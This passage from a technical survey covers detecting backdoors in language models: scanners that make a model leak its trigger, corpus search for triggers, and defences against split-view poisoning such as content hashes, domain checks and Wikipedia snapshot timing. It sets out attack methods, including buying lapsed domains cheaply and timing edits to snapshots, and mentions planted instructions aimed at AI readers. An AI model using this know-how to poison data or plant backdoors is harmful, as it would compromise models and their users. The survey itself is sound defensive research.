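The most useful clue may come from a model that has already learned the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples.

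The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Some outputs reproduce poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.

It scores each candidate string *x* by adding it to ordinary prompts and computing

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*),

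where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. All three quantities should be low if *x* contains the trigger:

- *A* is the average attention weight from the prompt to the candidate. (Attention is how a model combines information from different tokens.) It is low because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- *H* is mainly the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. It falls when the trigger forces a particular output.
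- *D* is the log probability of the answer that the model gave without the candidate. It falls when the trigger changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

This method detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 21 percent.

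Detecting a backdoor is easier than recovering a string to search for. Models often react to altered or incomplete triggers, and in the smallest model a single token of the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of the insecure-code models reacted to a string that did not resemble the true trigger. Such a string reveals the backdoor, but searching a corpus for it would not find the poisoned documents. A correct fragment is more useful because a search for it also finds the full trigger.

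Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, and a model may memorise 250 documents less well when they are scattered through a pretraining corpus. The leaking step can also fail after fine-tuning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested free generation on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it.

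### Testing many candidate triggers

A developer who knows which behaviour to look for can also try candidate triggers one by one. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one test they added each of about 24,000 candidate strings to some 150 prompts and ranked the strings by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, while three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found it.

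This is the closest recent work comes to automatic trigger scanning, but the team had put the true trigger on the list. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. A vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens allows more than 3 quadrillion possible three-token triggers, far too many to try.

Corpus search could make an imprecise ranking of candidate triggers useful. In an example from *CSO-LLM* (2026), a simple score ranked a sentiment classifier's true three-word trigger 1,892nd, because many ordinary positive words scored higher. At 20 milliseconds per candidate, infini-gram could count the occurrences of all 1,892 in a corpus in less than 40 seconds. The developer could then discard the candidates that never occur and start by reading the documents that contain the rare ones.

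Several other methods could supply candidates:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how to read a trigger token from a model's parameters without running it. Often one of the trigger's tokens is the top candidate in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. However, a single token may be too common to search for, and an attacker who controls the training and knows the method can hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.
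- *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.
- Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Nobody seems to have tested a trigger scanner together with a search of a pretraining corpus. Researchers could do so by running a scanner on the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned in pretraining, then searching an index of the same corpus for the scanner's top candidate triggers.

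### A worked query

Suppose a scanner flags the phrase "lantern seven marigold" as a possible trigger, and the developer has an index of the exact text the model trained on. A search returns 431 matches. If each of the three words makes up one in a million tokens and they occur independently, a corpus of 6 trillion tokens should contain the phrase about 0.000006 times. Somebody must therefore have copied the phrase, but people also copy song titles and advertising slogans, so the count alone does not show that it was planted as a trigger.

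Next, the developer groups the matches by website and removes duplicates. The matches include 140 copies of one short story. The other 291 are distinct documents on 212 websites.

The developer then reads what comes after the phrase. In the story, the sentence continues normally, but in the other 291 documents the text turns into gibberish. Reading the matches matters because a fixed continuation is not suspicious in itself. In one of infini-gram's corpora, the words "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occur 42 times, and the next word is always "Approach", because the full phrase is a textbook title. At ten seconds per document, reading all 431 matches takes about 72 minutes.

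The developer deletes the 291 documents but can keep the story, which shows the model the phrase without the gibberish. They then search for other phrases that the deleted documents share, in case the same attacker used another trigger. To check whether the deleted documents caused the behaviour, they could train two small models, one with those documents and one without.

If the phrase had 2 million matches instead, the developer could read only a sample. If 300 random matches contained nothing suspicious, the developer could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of all matches are poisoned, but that could still be 20,000 documents. If the phrase had no matches, the scanner might have recovered the wrong string, or the poisoned documents might spell it differently.

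### What a search can miss

A developer who doesn't suspect a particular trigger could try to examine every string that recurs. The four corpora behind infini-gram contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct strings. A program could still make one pass through the suffix array and list the strings that occur a few hundred times, because identical strings are next to each other in the array. But web text is full of harmless recurring strings, such as the 1.18 billion common five-word sequences that Google counted.

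Trying each of these on 150 prompts, as Hughes and colleagues did with their candidates, would take 177 billion model responses. If each prompt and response together contained 100 tokens, that would be about 18 trillion tokens, roughly as many as in FineWeb. A large laboratory could afford this with a small model. But the test would work only if the model had already learned the backdoor and the developer knew which behaviour to test for. Many harmless phrases also change a model's answers, so there would probably be very many false alarms.

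Triggers made of ordinary text are harder to search for, even when the developer knows them. The file paths that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger all contained a company's name, and the backdoor also responded to paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. A search for the name would return every ordinary page about the company. An AND query for both the name and the planted behaviour would narrow the results, provided the developer knows what the behaviour looks like.

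Exact search also misses altered spellings. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. It outperformed that method on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. Searching for several short pieces of a suspected trigger may therefore work better than searching for the whole string, though it would also return more false matches.

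*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. The tool represents words as lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and finds phrases that match a query even if some words are missing, added or replaced with similar ones. For example, it rates "bronze medals" as 0.62 similar to "gold medal", where 1 is identical. Its index for 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu takes up 21.6 terabytes, and 95 percent of searches take less than 0.28 seconds. The tool could find paraphrases of a trigger, but probably not misspellings of an invented word, because it has no good way to represent that word's meaning.

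Sometimes the trigger is not in the corpus. The secret prompts in *Winter Soldier* never appeared in the training data, and Souly and colleagues cite that work as a reason not to rely on data filtering alone. Some backdoors in *ToxScreen* had a politician's name as the trigger, although the training data referred to that person only in other ways.

Finally, searching training data requires access to it. Outsiders can search open corpora and parts of Common Crawl, but a match there doesn't show that a commercial model trained on the document, because filtering removes most pages. Finding no match proves little either, since the developer may also have used licensed or private text.

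### The advantage of moving second

Souly and colleagues argue that publicising poisoning attacks helps defenders more than attackers, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then adapt by inspecting both the dataset and the trained model.

The argument works well for fixed triggers. Once a poisoned document is in a stored corpus, the attacker can't change it, but the developer can search again whenever a better scanner or a new incident report appears. Knowing the trigger can also help the developer repair the model by training it on examples that directly oppose the planted behaviour.

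This advantage depends on the developer keeping the exact text used for training and having some clue to follow. It is worth much less if the developer gets the clue after the backdoor has done serious harm or after releasing the model's parameters, since copies will remain in use.

Developers collect web text repeatedly and some publish their filters, so an attacker can study the last defence before planting documents for the next corpus. A developer can therefore respond to the attacker's choices only in text already collected. The most practical response is to index each corpus before training and search it again when new information appears, including after the model is in use.

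## Checking that downloaded content is what the curators saw

A developer can search or filter only the content they hold. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses with captions or other notes, so each user has to download the files again. Publishers choose this format to save storage and avoid distributing other people's copyrighted or private material.

Suppose a dataset's curators find a photo of a lighthouse on a travel site in 2021 and add its address and caption to their list. In 2023 the site's owner stops paying for the domain name, and somebody else registers it and puts a different picture at the same address. A developer who downloads the dataset in 2024 receives the new picture with the old caption, although the published list has not changed. This is called split-view poisoning because the curators and the developer see different content at the same address.

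To catch it, the developer does not have to recognise poison. They only have to notice that the file has changed.

### Lapsed domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten such datasets, all lists of image links, an attacker could have taken over. They looked up every domain from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering each expired domain for sale. The table shows six of the datasets.

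| Dataset | Released | Images | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
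| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

Older datasets generally had more expired domains, but new ones were vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000. Its publishers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so some of the first domains had expired before the list was finished.

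An attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 41,000 or 75,000 images respectively, for about $60. An attack may need far fewer. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which they had replaced 1,000 images for each of 20 targets without changing the captions. The model gave the chosen image the attacker's label in six of ten cases, and a safety filter classified a harmless image as unsafe in nine of ten.

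The team also bought six expired domains for each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. They received about 15 million requests a month, many of them unrelated to the datasets. To exclude those, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's addresses on their domains and those addresses made up at least half of its requests there. By this measure, people downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. Across all the datasets, the team could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they answered every image request with an error message.

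"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" found no evidence that anyone had poisoned a dataset by taking over domains that host its images. A search of Conceptual Captions 3M for domains with more than ten images, where both the owner and the look of the images had changed, found only one. Its new owner was holding the domain for resale and answered every image request with an advert. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

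### Newer counts of dead links and reused domains

Nobody seems to have recounted the lapsed domains in these datasets since, but more recent studies count missing files. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports a re-crawl of image links from the DataComp dataset, in which 76.1 percent of the 372 million addresses tried by early April 2026 still returned a file. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a collection of text from the German academic web that users have to download again from its original addresses. In an August 2026 test with samples of 5,000 records, 36 percent of the web pages and 40 percent of the PDFs could still be downloaded.

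Sites also delete pages, move them or block automated downloads, so these figures are not estimates of how much an attacker could buy. But new owners do register lapsed domains quickly. The network security company Infoblox counted about 50,400 lapsed domains with generic endings such as .com re-registered each day in the first half of 2026, almost a fifth of all new registrations of that type. Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of the Past*, found 1.5 million re-registered domains in the company's data from 32 days in summer 2025, or about 47,000 a day. Infoblox's customers had looked up 66,000 of these, and the team classified about 9,000 of those as malicious, most often as gambling sites.

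These buyers mostly want visitors rather than influence over a model, but they exploit the same misplaced trust. Infoblox describes a marketing start-up whose domain expired after a larger company bought the business. Major media websites still had the domain's addresses embedded in their pages, and for years those addresses returned nothing. In February 2026 somebody registered the domain and began sending the websites' visitors to malware.

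### How a content hash works

The standard defence is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the bytes of a file. It works in four steps:

1. The curators download a file and compute its hash, usually with a function called SHA-256.
2. They publish the hash next to the file's address.
3. A developer later downloads the file from that address and computes its hash in the same way.
4. If the two hashes differ, the developer discards the file.

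Changing a single byte changes the whole hash. These two lines differ only by a full stop.

| Text | First 16 of the 64 digits of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

No one has published a way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so an attacker who buys a domain can't substitute a file that passes the check. Each hash takes up only 32 bytes, so the hashes for all of LAION-400M would fit in about 13 gigabytes.

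The hash check has 100 percent recall for split-view poisoning, however fluent or innocent-looking the poison is. No content-based filter comes close. But the hash check also rejects every file that has changed for a harmless reason. Websites resize images, recompress them or replace them with sharper versions, all of which change the bytes.

Carlini and colleagues measured how often hash checks reject harmless images, using an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, apparently almost all of them harmlessly, which gives a false positive rate of about 62 percent. A developer who discarded every image that failed the check would keep only a third of the original dataset.

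Text can be even less stable. In the *RefinedGAW* test, text from the downloaded copy exactly matched the stored text for only 5 percent of the web pages and 8 percent of the PDFs. Among files that were still available, a strict text check would have rejected about 86 percent of the web pages and 80 percent of the PDFs.

About 23 percent of all the PDF records were still byte-for-byte identical to the archived file, but at most 8 percent can have produced identical text. Most of the unchanged files therefore gave different text the second time, presumably because software extracted it differently. Curators who want to use hashes should compute them from the original file, not from the extracted text.

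### Looser fingerprints

A fingerprint that tolerates small changes can reduce false alarms. A perceptual hash depends on an image's visible pattern, so it usually stays the same when the image is resized or compressed. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But researchers have shown that an attacker can construct a different image with a matching hash, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that switching to perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack.

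For text, the equivalent is the overlap between short runs of words, which many pipelines already measure to remove duplicates. One of the looser tests in *RefinedGAW* accepts a page if its similarity to the stored version, based on runs of five words, is at least 0.8. A 500-word page that keeps all its original text can gain about 120 new words and still pass. That is more than three times the average length of the planted comments in the simulation by Graf and colleagues. Such a check can show that a page has been replaced or badly damaged, but it can miss a short addition.

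### Checking who owns the domain

The developer can also combine the strict hash with a check on the domain's creation date. A lapsed domain normally gets a new creation date when somebody registers it again. If that date is later than when the curators collected the page, the developer can drop every file from the domain, or at least every file whose hash has changed.

This combination could remove nearly all the false alarms. When Carlini and colleagues compared exact hashes in Conceptual Captions 3M, they found two more domains that appeared to have both changed their images and been bought again. In both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and then recovered it. Including the domain that served adverts, an investigator would have three suspicious domains to check instead of 1.8 million changed images.

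The domain check misses some changes that a hash would catch. Infoblox points out that a domain usually keeps its creation date when it changes owners without being deleted first, and that many national registries do not publish creation dates. Registration records rarely identify the owner, because privacy rules now hide most names. The registration also stays the same when an attacker breaks into a website or an owner changes their own pages.

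*What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) proposes a similar rule for websites, with a system that lets administrators reject links to recently registered domains. The sites it studied added such links only occasionally, so the rule would need few updates. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examined Maven Central, a public store of Java software that lets developers publish under a domain name they own but does not recheck ownership later. By April 2026, the store had 4,842 publisher names that were still linked to a domain after its original ownership had ended, with a median age of 3.5 years.

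### Comparing copies of a page over time

Graf and colleagues suggested comparing snapshots of a page and treating new comments as riskier. The comparison doesn't require a published hash, and it shows which passage is new, so a developer can keep the rest of the page.

Using an older copy works only if it dates from before the poisoning. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested this indirectly by looking in the Internet Archive for earlier copies of 9,676 Common Crawl pages that contained planted instructions for AI systems in October 2025. It found earlier copies for 89 to 95 percent of the pages, depending on the date.

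| Age of the earlier copy | Share that already contained planted instructions |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 65% |

Comparing each page with its copy from three months earlier would therefore have revealed new instructions on only about 7 percent of the pages. Going back a year would have raised this to about 35 percent, but it would also have flagged a year of ordinary edits. Instructions aimed at AI readers differ from pretraining poison, but the attacker's patience probably matters in the same way for both.

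Archives are also much less complete for images. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) checked 1,000 dead image links from CommonPool, the collection behind DataComp, and found that the Internet Archive had a record of only 21.3 percent of them.

### Edits timed to a Wikipedia snapshot

Wikipedia does not allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers use the official snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot is taken before they do, the bad edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for deliberately timing an edit so that a snapshot captures it before it is reverted. Checking a hash doesn't detect the edit, because the official copy contains it.

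At the time of the study, English Wikipedia made snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in a fixed order. The team could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. They combined these predictions with 18 months of records showing how long editors took to revert changes. The team made no edits to Wikipedia.

An edit counted as successful only if it was made before the earliest time the article might have been copied and remained until the latest. By this cautious definition, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would have ended up in the snapshot. The team repeated the analysis for 35 other languages and found rates from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. Smaller Wikipedias tended to be more vulnerable because their snapshots were more predictable.

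An attacker would have to try to poison every Wikipedia article to succeed with the estimated 6.5 percent. To get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, an attacker would need about 250 / 0.065 ≈ 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the accounts long before that. However, the reversal times come only from edits that somebody noticed. A plausible false statement could last far longer than ordinary vandalism, so the attacker would not need to time it carefully.

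Carlini and colleagues propose two defences. The first is to copy the articles in random order. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the snapshot takes 24 hours and an attacker can't predict when an article's turn will come, the share of articles protected is about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent.

The second defence is to take the snapshot, wait, and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Editors made half of all reversals within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so waiting a day instead of five minutes would cut the vandalism that remains from 50 to 10 percent. Both defences depend on somebody noticing the vandalism, so they would be less effective for rarely read articles and languages with few moderators.

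### When the corpus is distributed as text

Most large text corpora for language models don't have the split-view problem in this form. FineWeb and Dolma 3 contain the text itself, so every developer who downloads the same release gets the same documents. A hash of the release files still shows whether anyone altered the copy in transit or in storage, with almost no false alarms.

However, a matching hash shows only that content hasn't changed since the hash was computed, not that it was harmless to begin with. If an attacker buys a lapsed domain before Common Crawl visits it, or puts up a new page and waits, the hash will be computed from the poisoned text and every later check will pass. The output of anti-AI tools that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl, including the one page that reached FineWeb, was already junk when the crawler first fetched it.

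LAION withdrew LAION-5B, its dataset of image links, in December 2023 after a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory found that some links to illegal material had passed its filters. Checking hashes would not have caught this material, because the images were already illegal when LAION collected the links and their hashes would have matched.

A developer could also keep a list of hashes of known poisoned documents and delete anything that matches. This would efficiently remove exact copies from other corpora, but it would fail against a service like Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request.

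### What publishers have adopted

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. The maintainers of six, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, then began to offer SHA-256 hashes of the images. The team also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains.

Hashes help only if the download software checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two datasets of faces, already came with hashes. For each dataset, the team examined six popular download scripts and found only one that could verify them. Three more datasets were released after the team first published its warning, and none included hashes.

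The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, so it does not expose a new kind of weakness. The team replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked the protection. They also acknowledged that curators had a good reason to omit it, because strict checking discards so much usable data. LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

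A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by downloading the files soon after the list appears and reusing the stored copy for later models. Few domains will have lapsed by then, and fewer images will have changed than after a longer wait.

### Official guidance and provenance records

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on the subject. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), is not legally binding. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

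For lists of addresses, it tells curators to publish a hash of every file, download the files again periodically, and remove or review any that have changed. It tells downloaders to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. For sources such as Wikipedia, it repeats the proposals to collect pages in random order and add a review period.

It also recommends signed provenance records, which show where each document came from and what happened to it. Whoever adds or changes a document creates a new entry and signs it with a private cryptographic key. Editing or deleting old entries leaves evidence. If the stored data fail a certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should stop and audit the whole database.

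Such records would catch tampering by an employee or intruder after the crawl, which no web-page check can do. They would also make an investigation much faster, because a developer who finds one poisoned page could list everything that came from the same site or arrived by the same route. But a signature only identifies who vouched for a document, and that person may not have known it was poisoned.

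Carlini and colleagues also suggest publishing the lists of addresses and hashes in a public log. Every user could then confirm that they had received the same list as everyone else, even if an attacker had taken over the publisher's server.

Later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that adding more clean data offers little protection against a backdoor. This casts doubt on the guidance's suggestion to outnumber the poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them.

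The NSA guidance is much less helpful for ordinary web crawls, which have no trusted curators and no original approved version to hash. It suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would be a poor rule for text, since most original writing appears in only one place while copied spam appears in many. The guidance also recommends that organisations that can't check the data properly avoid web-crawled datasets until some system for establishing trust exists. A language model developer who followed that advice would have to give up most of their pretraining corpus.
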